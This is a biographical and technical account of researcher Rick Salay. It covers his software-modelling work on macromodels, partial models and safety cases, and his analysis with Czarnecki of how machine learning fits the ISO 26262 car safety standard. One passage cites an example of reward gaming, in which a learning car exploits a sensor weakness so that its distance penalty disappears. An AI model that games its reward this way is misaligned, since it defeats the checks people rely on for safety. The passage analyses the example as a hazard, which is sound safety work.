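# Rick Salay: from software modelling to the safety of machine learning in automated driving

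## Who is Rick Salay, and what is his position now?

Rick Salay is a systems engineering researcher in Canada who came to research after about 15 years in commercial software. At the University of Toronto, he studied how engineers describe software before they build it, and what they can conclude while parts of a design are still undecided. Around 2017, he turned to automated driving at the University of Waterloo. There he worked with Krzysztof Czarnecki, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, on how to show that a car is safe when it relies on machine learning to see.

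He matters to that subject mainly because he began working on it early. In September 2017, Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Czarnecki released an analysis of how machine learning affects ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Automated driving systems already relied on deep neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, and carmakers had to reconcile those networks with a standard designed for conventional software.

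### Models, learned components and safety cases

A software model is a structured description of a software system, often a diagram with formal rules, that engineers use to design or analyse it. For example, a model of a car's central locking might show two states, locked and unlocked, with arrows for the events that switch between them, such as a key press or a signal from the crash sensor. Because the arrows obey fixed rules, a program can search the diagram for problems, such as a sequence of events that leaves the doors locked after a crash. Engineers can do this before the code exists, and later check the code against the model.

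An ML component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from a model trained on data, not from written code. ("Model" has a different meaning here, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.) The ML component at the centre of Salay's later work is the perception component, which turns an automated vehicle's sensor data into facts about its surroundings, such as where other cars are. Instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, people usually mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and a training program adjusts a deep network's numbers until its answers agree with the marks closely enough. The result can be better than older computer vision methods. But as the University of Waterloo explains on its project page *AssuredAI*, a dataset is not a complete specification, and people cannot read a deep network the way they read program code.

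A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has one main claim, such as that a shuttle bus is acceptably safe on a certain campus route in daylight. Narrower claims should together establish the main one, for example that the brakes stop the bus within a given distance and that the perception component very rarely misses a pedestrian inside that distance. Test results and analyses support each narrower claim. This structure lets a critic find and challenge the weak step. Engineers have long experience of what evidence is sufficient for brakes but much less for perception components, and Salay's Waterloo papers are largely about that gap.

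### Education, industry and Toronto

Salay earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in Systems Design Engineering at Waterloo, according to the University of Toronto's homepage *Rick Salay*. He then held a series of senior software design posts, ending as chief architect at InSystems Technologies, now owned by Oracle. Neither university gives dates for this period. The earliest paper in dblp's *Rick Salay*, his entry in a large online index of computer science publications, is from a 2007 doctoral symposium, which would put his years in industry roughly between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s.

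He wrote that first paper as a doctoral student in computer science at Toronto, and completed his thesis, on the intentions behind software models, in 2011. In 2016 he co-edited the proceedings of the same conference's doctoral symposium. On his homepage he described his research as developing "formal theories about non-formal concepts", meaning what the people who draw models intend and what they are unsure of. As one might expect of a former chief architect, he wanted these theories to provide a foundation for software tools that would help practitioners.

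After his doctorate, he stayed at Toronto as a research associate. Much of his work there was on partial models, in which modellers mark what they have not yet decided. Waterloo later credited him with ten years at Toronto in total, which probably includes the doctorate, since 2007 to 2017 is ten years.

Salay wrote about cars well before he wrote about machine learning. In 2012 he published work with Shige Wang and Vivien Suen on managing related models in vehicle control software. In 2017 he and several Toronto colleagues published a method for finding which parts of an automotive safety case need rechecking when the system changes. He therefore already knew safety cases and their use in the car industry when he started working on perception.

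### The return to Waterloo

Salay most likely returned in 2017 to the University of Waterloo, where he earned his first two degrees. His Toronto homepage, last modified on 23 March 2017, lists him as a research associate at both universities. The September 2017 paper on ISO 26262 lists only Waterloo. Judging by these two dates alone, he held both posts for a time and had made Waterloo his main base by the autumn.

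Another copy of the University of Toronto's *Rick Salay* has the same text, listing the same two posts, but gives its modification date as 4 April 2012. If that date were right, the Waterloo post would go back five years further. The date was probably not changed when he later updated the page, because the text names autonomous vehicles among his interests and dblp lists no paper by him on automated driving, or with Czarnecki, before 2017. He may still have had a minor Waterloo affiliation at some earlier point.

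The email address on Salay's homepage belongs to Czarnecki's group, which he may have joined through Marsha Chechik, the Toronto computer scientist with whom he published most. Czarnecki had been writing papers with Chechik since 2013, and Chechik also co-wrote the first conference paper to carry both Salay's and Czarnecki's names, in 2017. That paper concerns design choices in families of related software products, a subject of research at Toronto, and does not involve machine learning.

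### Czarnecki and the WISE Lab

The Waterloo Intelligent Systems Engineering Lab (WISE Lab) is Czarnecki's research group. Before coming to Waterloo, he worked at DaimlerChrysler Research in Germany from 1995 to 2002. There, according to his biography *Krzysztof Czarnecki*, he worked on better ways of developing software for business, cars and aircraft. He also co-wrote *Generative Programming* (2000), a book on assembling software automatically from components. Like Salay, he came to automated driving from software engineering, after working in industry.

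The lab builds and tests systems as well as doing theoretical work, and it has a research car called Autonomoose. The University of Waterloo's *New research agreement advances engineering of safe automotive software* (2018) names the car as the testbed for a five-year project with Japan. Czarnecki led the project with Ichiro Hasuo of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, and a Japanese government agency paid for it. Waterloo valued the project at $1.4 million in 2018 and put its funding at $1.2 million in 2021.

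Salay's contribution to a result can be easy to miss. The University of Waterloo's *Collaboration with Japan yields new AV safety tool* (2021) announced a mathematical method for calculating safety margins. Sensors and learned software can place an obstacle further away than it is, so the car may need extra braking distance, and the method helps engineers work out systematically how much. The announcement credits a Waterloo team under Czarnecki and does not mention Salay, but dblp lists him as second author, after Tsutomu Kobayashi, of a paper on this problem at the NASA symposium where the researchers presented the method.

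Czarnecki still headed the lab in July 2025. In AutoTrader.ca's *edge cases are the final frontier for self driving vehicles* (2025), he said self-driving technology was 99 per cent of the way there, which he thought too little for mainstream adoption: "We need to add a whole bunch more nines." Each additional nine means a tenfold cut in the remaining failures. Modest testing will reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred cases but not one that occurs once in ten million, and a safety case has to deal with the rarer kind.

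### Co-authors

Salay has nearly always published with others, and his list of co-authors reflects the course of his career fairly well. Excluding preprints, edited proceedings and his thesis, dblp lists 76 publications by him up to 2022: 68 conference and workshop papers, seven journal articles and a book chapter. The numbers in brackets below are counts of joint publications.

| Period | Publications | Most frequent co-authors |
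|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 8 | John Mylopoulos (4), Steve Easterbrook (4), Marsha Chechik (3) |
| 2012–2016 | 34 | Marsha Chechik (29), Michalis Famelis (11), Alessio Di Sandro (8), Sahar Kokaly (5) |
| 2017–2022 | 34 | Marsha Chechik (17), Krzysztof Czarnecki (14), Sahar Kokaly (7), Gabriele Taentzer (5) |

Chechik appears on 49 of the 76. Her own list, the University of Toronto's *Publications and Selected Talks*, covers the automatic checking of programs, the merging of models and the management of software that exists in many variants. She worked with Salay on uncertainty in design. In 2012 this work won them the best paper award at the international requirements engineering conference, shared with Jennifer Horkoff, and a distinguished paper award at the International Conference on Software Engineering, one of the field's main meetings, shared with Famelis.

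After the move, from 2018 to 2022, Salay published 14 papers with Chechik and 13 with Czarnecki, including two with both. He kept up the Toronto work for as long as he kept publishing, so the common description of his career as software models first and machine learning second is only roughly right. The later joint papers drew on both subjects. One of them, from 2022, bases requirements for machine vision on what a person can still recognise in a degraded image.

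The table undercounts the younger members of the Waterloo group, because much of their work with Salay came out as preprints. Vahdat Abdelzad, a postdoctoral fellow, and Buu Phan, Taylor Denouden and Sachin Vernekar wrote with him repeatedly in 2018 and 2019, mostly on how a network might detect that an input is unlike anything in its training data. Matt Angus and Samin Khan worked with him on networks that label every pixel of a road scene.

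Salay also worked with companies. In 2020 he and Czarnecki published a paper with a group at the chip maker Intel on driving rules that allow for uncertain perception, which the University of Waterloo lists among his work. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, then developed a safety case for perception components with engineers from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO. One of the engineers, Toshihiro Nakae, had served with Salay on the programme committee of SafeAI 2020, a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence. According to SafeAI's *Organizing Committee*, the other members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, so by then Salay was reviewing papers for a field well outside automotive engineering.

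### His present position

In June 2026, the lab's profile page at the University of Waterloo, *Rick Salay*, still listed him as a research associate with more than 75 peer-reviewed papers. A research associate is a member of a university's research staff. Neither Waterloo nor Toronto lists him as a professor.

The profile is still online, but it dates from about 2021 or 2022. It describes Salay as having been at the lab for "the past 5 years", and he moved in 2017. It also credits him with "over 75" papers. The dblp count was 72 at the end of 2021 and 76 at the end of 2022, but dblp misses a few items, including the 2018 conference version of the ISO 26262 analysis, so either year fits. His place on the lab's list of people is weak evidence that he still works there, because the University of Waterloo's *Profiles* also includes a master's student whose own entry gives February 2022 as the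 end of the degree.

His publications stop at about the same time. By the same count he published nine papers in 2019, seven in 2020, one in 2021 and four in 2022. His last preprint, from September 2022, deals with unfamiliar objects in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The July 2025 version of dblp lists nothing by him after that. The lab carried on, and the University of Waterloo's publication page *object detection* lists a 2025 conference paper by Chengjie Huang, Abdelzad, Sean Sedwards and Czarnecki. All four had written with Salay before, but he is not an author of this paper.

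Other researchers still use his work. The safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) follows ISCaP, a template that Salay and colleagues published with DENSO in 2021.

A publication gap this long would be odd for a professor with students to supervise, but less so for a research associate, whose time may go to an industrial partner's project that produces no papers. A return to industry could also explain the gap. As of late 2026, Waterloo lists Salay as a research associate in the WISE Lab, but the text of that page is probably four or five years old, and whether he still works there is unconfirmed.

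## What did he work on at Toronto?

At Toronto, Salay studied what engineers know about their diagrams but rarely write down. His doctorate was about the purpose of each diagram and how its author meant it to fit with the others. After that he worked mostly on how to record decisions that are still open. From about 2016 he also worked on how to keep a safety case up to date as the system changes.

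### The doctorate

His doctoral thesis was *Using Modeler Intent in Software Engineering* (2011). He had outlined the problem four years earlier in a doctoral symposium paper, *Towards a Formal Framework for Multimodeling in Software Engineering*. That paper lists two Toronto computer scientists, John Mylopoulos and Steve Easterbrook, as his supervisors, but not Marsha Chechik, who later became his main co-author.

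Engineers usually need many models to describe one system. Showing the order of messages between parts takes a different notation from showing how the parts connect. Engineers also have to split up large models to keep them readable, and a customer and a programmer want to see different things. A project can easily have dozens of diagrams. People draw each one for a reason, but they tend not to write the reason down.

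Salay observed that a relation between two models usually comes from a step in an engineer's work, such as adding detail to a rough model or merging two colleagues' models into one. Each kind of step has its own requirement. A detailed model must still agree with the rough one, and a merged model must contain everything in the originals. If engineers record the step, a program can check after every later edit that the models still meet the requirement.

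### Macromodels

In *Using Macromodels to Manage Collections of Related Models*, Salay, Mylopoulos and Easterbrook (2009) proposed adding a diagram, called a macromodel, in which each box stands for a whole model and each link for a relation that the modellers intend to hold between models. A box may also stand for a model that nobody has drawn yet, so a team can use the macromodel as a plan.

Every type of link has a formal definition. One of their examples connects two diagrams of a library system. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between objects when someone borrows a book, and an object diagram shows which objects are connected. The link between the two requires every object in the first diagram to appear in the second, and every message to travel along a connection between its sender and receiver.

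The researchers built a prototype tool, MCAST, on top of an Eclipse-based framework that Salay, Chechik and colleagues had described in *An Eclipse-Based Tool Framework for Software Model Management*. MCAST passes the rules to Kodkod, a program that searches for structures satisfying a set of logical constraints. They tried it four times on the library diagrams:

- With everything in place, the tool accepted the pair.
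- When they deleted the record of which message uses which connection, it rejected the pair.
- When they marked that record as incomplete, it filled in the missing part, which was possible in only one way.
- When they also removed the connection between the lending desk and the loans database, it found no way to complete the record, so the two diagrams contradicted each other.

The last two results matter most in practice, because engineers often regard such records as overhead and never finish them. But Kodkod searches only up to a size limit, so its failure to find a solution proves that none exists only if the researchers can show that the limit is large enough.

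For a larger example, they used a European telecommunications standard for letting people register at any terminal in a private phone network. It contains three models with 42 diagrams in total. Building a macromodel of part of it by hand, without MCAST, helped them understand how the diagrams fitted together. This is fairly weak evidence, because the people who found the macromodel helpful were its inventors, and Salay had already used the same standard for his first trials in 2007. Salay and colleagues also acknowledged that, because the diagrams were already finished, the example could not show whether a macromodel would guide a project from the start.

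Work on the idea of intent continued after the thesis. The University of Toronto's *Project M7 Support for Capturing and Inferring Model Roles*, which builds on Salay's papers with Mylopoulos, treats a model's role as a set of constraints on its content and its relations to other models. Since few modellers would write these constraints down, the project proposed to infer them, possibly with machine learning. A program would guess the simplest rule that selects a diagram's content from the full model, and the modeller could correct the guess. *Model transformation intents and their properties* (Lucio, Amrani and colleagues, 2014), which Salay co-authored, applied the idea of intent to programs that turn one model into another and tested it on a case from the car industry.

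### Partial models

Partial models mark the decisions a modeller has not yet made, which ordinary notations often hide. If two arrows leave the same state on the same event, a colleague cannot tell whether the modeller wants to let the system take either one or has not yet chosen between them.

In *Language Independent Refinement Using Partial Modeling* (2012), Salay, Famelis and Chechik gave the marks an exact meaning. A partial model stands for the set of all complete models that its author might still end up with. Each decision removes some of them, until one is left. Like Salay, Michalis Famelis, then a student at Toronto, had come to the subject from work on managing sets of interdependent models, the topic of his master's thesis.

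The three researchers distinguished four types of partiality, which a modeller can combine:

| Type | What is undecided | Example from a diagram of vehicle types |
|---|---|---|
| May | Whether an element exists | There may or may not be a hovercraft |
| Abs (abstraction) | How many elements a mark stands for | "Size-related attributes" later becomes length, interior height and exterior height |
| Var (variable) | Whether two elements are the same | "Number of doors" belongs to an unnamed class, which later turns out to be the car |
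| OW (open world) | Whether the model is complete | A diagram with only a car and a vehicle later gains a length attribute |

Salay and colleagues defined the four types by starting with a finished model and writing logical rules that only that model satisfied. Under these rules, every named element exists, each name stands for one element, no two names stand for the same element, and nothing else exists. Each type of partiality drops one of these rules, for the whole model in OW and for a single element in the others, so more models qualify. The method doesn't depend on what the diagram is about, so the same marks work in any notation that has a formal description of its elements and relations.

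They also wrote the vehicle example in Alloy, a language for automatic logical analysis, and ran seven checks. Five took less than half a second. Showing that one set of requirements contradicted itself took 65 seconds, a long time for a toy example, because the tool had to rule out every possible model up to its size limit.

Salay, Chechik and Horkoff applied the marks to an earlier stage of a project in *Managing Requirements Uncertainty with Partial Models*, the award-winning requirements paper of 2012. At that stage, questions are often open because people disagree. In their example, a team planning a program to schedule meetings disagrees about whether the organiser or the participants should pick the date. The team can mark the point as open, continue with the rest, and later record the decision and the reason for it.

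### All, some or none

An engineer with a partial model can still ask whether the system will have a certain property. The answer is "all" if every completion has the property, "none" if no completion has it, and "some" otherwise. The central-locking model from earlier, with its two states and a key that switches between them, is small enough to work through. Suppose the team has not decided on three further arrows:

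- The doors lock when the car moves off.
- The doors unlock after a crash.
- The doors unlock when someone pulls the inside handle.

Each arrow can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions. The team then adds the constraint that if the doors lock by themselves, they must also unlock after a crash. The property to check is that the doors can unlock without the key.

| Locks when moving off | Unlocks after a crash | Unlocks by handle | Allowed by the constraint | Can unlock without the key |
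|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | **No** |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six completions remain, and five of them have the property, so the answer is "some". The first row is the counterexample. If the team now decides that the doors will lock when the car moves off, that leaves only the last two rows, and the answer becomes "all". It will stay "all" whatever the team decides about the handle, because further decisions can only remove completions. So the team can rely on the property before it finishes the design.

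Famelis, Salay and Chechik avoided writing out the table in *Partial Models* (2012) by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true. They used it to check whether there is an allowed completion with the property and whether there is one without it. If the solver finds both, the answer is "some". If it finds only the first, the answer is "all", and if only the second, "none". The solver also returns the completion it found, so the engineer gets a counterexample without extra work.

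Their example is a file-sharing program with six possible designs. The client has not said what should happen after a download finishes, or whether users may restart a finished download. Two designs break a rule of the team's code generator, and two others have a state in which the user cannot cancel. The remaining two differ only in whether they allow a restart, so if the team insists that users can always cancel, it still has to ask the client only about restarting.

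### The 2012 evaluation

Famelis and colleagues then tested whether one partial model was faster to work with than a list of separate models. They generated random models with 30, 240, 930 or 2,550 elements, and gave each 5, 50, 100 or 200 possible completions. They varied the logical form of the property and made sure that the answers included "all", "some" and "none".

Checking a property was always faster with the partial model than by going through the list. It was about 2.5 times as fast with 5 completions, and between 20 and 30 times as fast with 50 or more.

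The results were much worse for the second task, which was to build a new partial model containing only the completions that had the property. With 5 completions, the partial model took at least 20 times as long as the list. It was moderately faster only with 200 completions and the three smaller model sizes, where it was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast.

Since random formulas may not resemble real designs, the researchers added a case study on UMLet, an open-source program for drawing software diagrams. UMLet had a bug that could place a copied and pasted item underneath other items. The researchers added a fix to the program's model, using a new object that moves the pasted item to the top. The fix broke two consistency rules because the new object had no class, which left its operation without a class too. There were several ways to repair each violation, giving 220 compatible combinations.

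| Question about the 220 alternatives | Answer | Speed compared with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Does pasting still create a new item? | All | 31 times as fast |
| Does the pasted item land on top? | Some | 31 times as fast |
| Which alternatives fail to fix the bug? | Those without the "move to top" operation | About 5 times as slow |
| Which alternatives remain after filtering? | A smaller partial model | About 20 times as slow |

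An engineer would most want answers to the slow questions, since knowing that some of 220 repairs work is not much help without knowing which. The paper gives ratios, not running times, so 20 times as slow may still mean a short wait. The diagnosis was also unsurprising, since it amounts to saying that a repair does not work if the fix is removed from it. The number of completions can double with every undecided element, but the tests stopped at 220. The evaluation supports using partial models for quick checks on large sets of alternatives. It does not really support the abstract's broader claim of "minimal additional cost", and it leaves open whether working engineers would take the trouble to mark what they have not decided.

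Uncertainty is also a central theme of Salay's later work on perception, but the word means something different there. In software modelling, Famelis and colleagues define it as "multiple possibilities", without probabilities, and the modeller can remove it by making a decision. A decision cannot settle whether a blurred shape in a camera image is a pedestrian. Salay's University of Waterloo profile lists uncertainty and machine learning side by side among his fields, but it is only an inference that the first interest led to the second.

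### Compliance and safety cases

The connection between his modelling work and car safety is much better documented. It came through his work with Sahar Kokaly, a doctoral student at McMaster University whom Chechik co-supervised with Tom Maibaum. *Model management for regulatory compliance* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2016) starts with a company that must satisfy several standards at once. The standards may overlap or conflict, they change over time, and the company has to collect evidence for every claim of compliance. If it sells a family of similar products, it has to repeat much of this work for each one.

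This resembles the problem of Salay's thesis, with many documents that depend on one another and no good record of how. The researchers' solution was to treat the standard, the system design and the safety case as models too, so that the existing methods for relating and checking models would apply to them. (They often write "assurance case", a broader term that also covers properties such as security and privacy.)

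Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2016), in *A Model Management Approach for Assurance Case Reuse Due to System Evolution*, applied this to a system that changes after its safety case is complete. If engineers alter the controller of a sliding door, for example, they may have to review the entire safety case unless they have a record of what depends on what. A program can use that record to follow the links from the altered part and find the claims and evidence that the change might affect. The paper's method produces an incomplete new safety case from the parts that engineers can reuse, with guidance on how to fill the gaps. Kokaly and colleagues demonstrated it on a car subsystem under ISO 26262.

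A program that only follows links will flag too much, so Kokaly, Salay and colleagues worked on a more precise version in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (2017). Kokaly's *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (2019) lists several ways to narrow the result. One is to separate the parts that need rewriting from those that only need checking again. Another is to leave a claim alone if the new evidence for it is stronger than the old. Her case study was a lane management system, with three scenarios in which the design changes.

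The group built these methods into its software. Alessio Di Sandro led the development of MMINT, a general tool for managing collections of models, and Nick Fung led the development of MMINT-A, which extends it to assurance cases. General Motors and NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, supported the project that funded Kokaly's doctorate. She began working part-time for General Motors in 2016. Kokaly wrote in her acknowledgements that she had worked very closely with Salay and that he had helped her shape the research.

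By March 2017, Salay's Toronto homepage described diagrams as a way to manage the complexity of large safety-critical systems and listed software safety assurance among his interests.

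## What did he and Czarnecki say machine learning does to the car safety standard?

Salay came to machine learning through ISO 26262, the car safety standard he had worked with at Toronto in his research with Sahar Kokaly on safety cases. In 2017 he, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki asked whether engineers could still follow the standard when part of the software was learned from training data. They concluded that a good deal of it still applied, but that it relied on complete specifications, which a perception component probably cannot have.

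### How ISO 26262 works

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they rate each hazardous event by severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event matters) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid harm). The three ratings determine the ASIL. Steering that locks at motorway speed would rate badly on all three and get a D, the highest level. Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, and every requirement they derive from that goal inherits its ASIL.

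Part 6 of the standard covers software and follows the V model, named for the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left side by turning the safety requirements into an architecture, the architecture into unit designs, and the unit designs into code, checking each result against the specification from the previous step. They work up the right side by testing the units individually, then together, and then testing the complete software against the safety requirements. Tables list techniques for each step and how strongly the standard recommends them at each ASIL. For example, the standard makes no recommendation for or against running independent versions of a function in parallel at levels A and B, but recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

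The standard is based on the idea that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. It mainly covers how carefully engineers build the software, rather than how to measure how often it fails. This approach doesn't suit a trained network well, because the network will nearly always make some errors however carefully people build it.

### New hazards and new faults

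In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) identified five problem areas in the standard's 2011 edition. One was the definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from malfunctions. Someone could also get hurt when every part of the car works as designed. A driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road, and a driver who has relied on one for years may lose the skill to take over. The standard already required engineers to consider foreseeable misuse, but the researchers thought this too simple because automation changes how people drive. They recommended widening the definition to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle.

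They also considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, on programs that "game" their reward. For example, a car penalised for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. Salay and his co-authors did not think this required a new definition, since engineers can trace the behaviour to a fault in the reward. Neither this paper nor the 2018 report that followed it takes a position on AI risk beyond driving.

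Machine learning also brings its own faults, for instance in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. The researchers argued that these faults still cause an ordinary kind of failure, a wrong output for some input, so the standard's existing failure analysis applies. They recommended requiring tools designed to find these faults, such as a method for tracing misclassifications back to bad training data.

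### Why "pedestrian" has no complete specification

The V model assumes that engineers can completely specify what a component should do. A training set is not such a specification, because it is a finite list of examples, which may be unrepresentative, and does not cover every possible input. Training does not count as verification either, because the training program fits the network to those same examples.

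Bernd Spanfelner and colleagues had argued in 2012 that it may be impossible to write the missing specification for perception. Salay and colleagues supported this argument with psychology research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. For instance, a rule might define a pedestrian as anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright. That rule would exclude a person in a wheelchair and include a shop-window mannequin. Each fix to the rule is likely to create new exceptions.

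The researchers took this as an argument for machine learning, because programmers cannot write code to a specification that nobody can produce. They recommended conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible. Elsewhere, they wanted the standard to require partial specifications where engineers can write them, along with requirements for the training set and measures of how well it covers the possible inputs. Such a partial specification may never become complete, unlike the partial models from Salay's Toronto years.

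Their example was the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Engineers can build the rule into training or use it afterwards to discard false detections, and it applies even to images that nobody has collected. But it doesn't help when the system misses a real pedestrian, which is usually the more dangerous error.

Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that improving the training set alone could reduce errors enough at a high ASIL. They therefore wanted the standard to require fault tolerance. One option was to use several pedestrian recognisers with different training sets and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a possible mistake. Another was a "safety envelope", which restricts the learned component to choosing among actions already known to be safe.

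### Techniques written for code

The researchers counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units. They sorted those 34 by whether engineers could use them on an ML component unchanged, with changes, or not at all. About 40 per cent of the 34, or roughly 14 techniques, did not apply.

Testing with boundary values works unchanged, because the tester doesn't need to know how the component works inside. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which people read the implementation step by step, needs adapting. A ban on using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network.

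They recommended stating each requirement by its intent and maturity. The variable-name rule is meant to keep readers from getting confused and overlooking bugs, so the standard could instead require accepted techniques for making an implementation clearer. This would also help programmers who use less common styles of programming language. The disadvantage is that intent is harder to audit, because an inspector can see whether a name appears twice but has no comparable test for whether a network is clear enough.

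In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2020), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues called this work the first attempt at such an analysis. They objected that it did not cover how well the remaining techniques work against the new faults and hazards. That is a serious gap, because a technique can apply to a network and still find few of its errors.

### What the 2018 report added

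In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through every software requirement in Part 6 and proposed new wording where the old wording did not fit. They counted 83 methods, compared with 75 in an earlier count. The earlier count probably left out the coding guidelines, since their list has exactly eight of them.

They attributed most of the trouble to two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the unreadability of trained networks. To measure the effect, they calculated for each ASIL *a* a score

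S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) × R(*m*, *a*) ÷ Σ R(*m*, *a*)

where C(*m*) is 1 if method *m* remains usable and 0 if it does not, and R(*m*, *a*) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four ASILs, the scores were:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
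| Specification exists, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A deep network for perception has both problems, a case the table doesn't cover. A method would have to work despite both, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods could still apply.

The new requirements begin with a "decision gate", where engineers must show that they need machine learning. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but Salay and Czarnecki thought programmers could implement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" with suitable sensors and signal processing. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for pedestrians, so the simpler requirement is sometimes enough. It fails if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit.

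Where engineers do need machine learning, they must write the strongest partial specification they can and set requirements for the data, including better representation of riskier situations. They must also choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and check why each test passed or failed. A network may pass for the wrong reason, for example by responding to the average brightness of an image.

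The report also describes partial specifications other than the height limit. One useful kind is an invariant, which requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes in a certain way. If F is the pedestrian classifier and g adds snow to an image I, then F(g(I)) should equal F(I). Engineers can use this to generate new training images and to test the network. Defining a pedestrian by body parts is less promising, because nobody can completely specify an arm or a leg either. Salay and Czarnecki called this a grounding problem, and suggested model types that represent the body as a set of movable parts.

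They also found a better use for the height limit, now eight feet. When the network's confidence is low, a simple program can treat any object below that height as a pedestrian. This protects people the network might otherwise miss, but only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledged that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

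Test failures pose another difficulty, one with no neat solution. ISO 26262 allows a very low rate of random hardware failures, but its software testing rules treat every failure on a known test case as serious. Trained networks usually fail some tests. The report proposes reducing the error rate to a level that suits the ASIL and using fault tolerance to handle the remaining errors.

### What happened to the standards

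ISO covers hazards that involve no malfunction in a separate document, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It addresses harm from inadequate specifications or performance and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is close to the wider definition of a hazard that Salay and his co-authors wanted, but their paper did not prompt it, since ISO was already working on the document in 2017 and the paper cites it.

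In December 2024, ISO published a separate document covering machine learning, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says that engineers apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 to the rest.

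Much of the ISO document resembles the 2018 report. The draft had clauses on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning and on defining the space of possible inputs. The published version recommends redundancy and data augmentation, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). Other researchers had proposed similar measures, so the resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced ISO.

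ISO/PAS 8800 also comes close to stating requirements by intent. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes it as setting out what engineers must achieve but leaving open how they can verify it, which is a drawback of stating requirements this way.

ISO 26262 itself has changed less. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is still the current edition for software, and it covers only malfunctions, not normal performance. Its revision began in October 2024, according to the German standards body DIN. The safety company UL predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and would not appear until 2027. The consultancy Omnex (2026) now gives the second quarter of 2028. If UL is right about the content, the kind of change Salay and his colleagues asked for will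 come more than ten years after their paper.

### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, without separate components for finding lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues objected that ISO 26262 depends on dividing a system into stable parts that people can understand and check one at a time. A network may develop parts of its own during training, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them. In some cases, an end-to-end system also needs an exponentially larger training set. In the body of the paper, they recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use. In the conclusion, they went further and said the standard should "only allow the use of ML at the component level". The 2018 report assumes that engineers follow this rule.

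Salay and Czarnecki's objection to end-to-end systems was mainly about whether anyone can assess them. They gave no evidence that end-to-end cars drive worse and acknowledged recent successes.

The case for end-to-end learning is stronger than their short treatment suggests. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that in a chain of separate components, errors build up, information gets lost, and each part may pursue a slightly different objective. For instance, if perception passes on only a box labelled "pedestrian", the planner receives no information that the person is looking at a phone. Salay's own argument about specifications also supports end-to-end learning, since nobody can completely specify good driving at a busy junction either. Ullrich and colleagues also list drawbacks, namely lost interpretability, harder verification and, in early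 systems, greater sensitivity to unfamiliar data.

Keeping machine learning inside components does not remove the assessment problem either. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that engineers often fine-tune a general-purpose network for a particular task. This changes the network's weights, so any earlier validation no longer holds.

Carmakers are adopting machine learning while this question remains open. The London company Wayve builds its system on end-to-end learning, and its September 2026 agreement with Mercedes-Benz was its third production deal for consumer cars in nine months, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026). These deals show that the method is commercially attractive, but they provide little evidence about whether it is safe without a human, because the Mercedes product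 is driving assistance and the London rides that Wayve launched with Uber are supervised (Wayve, 2026).

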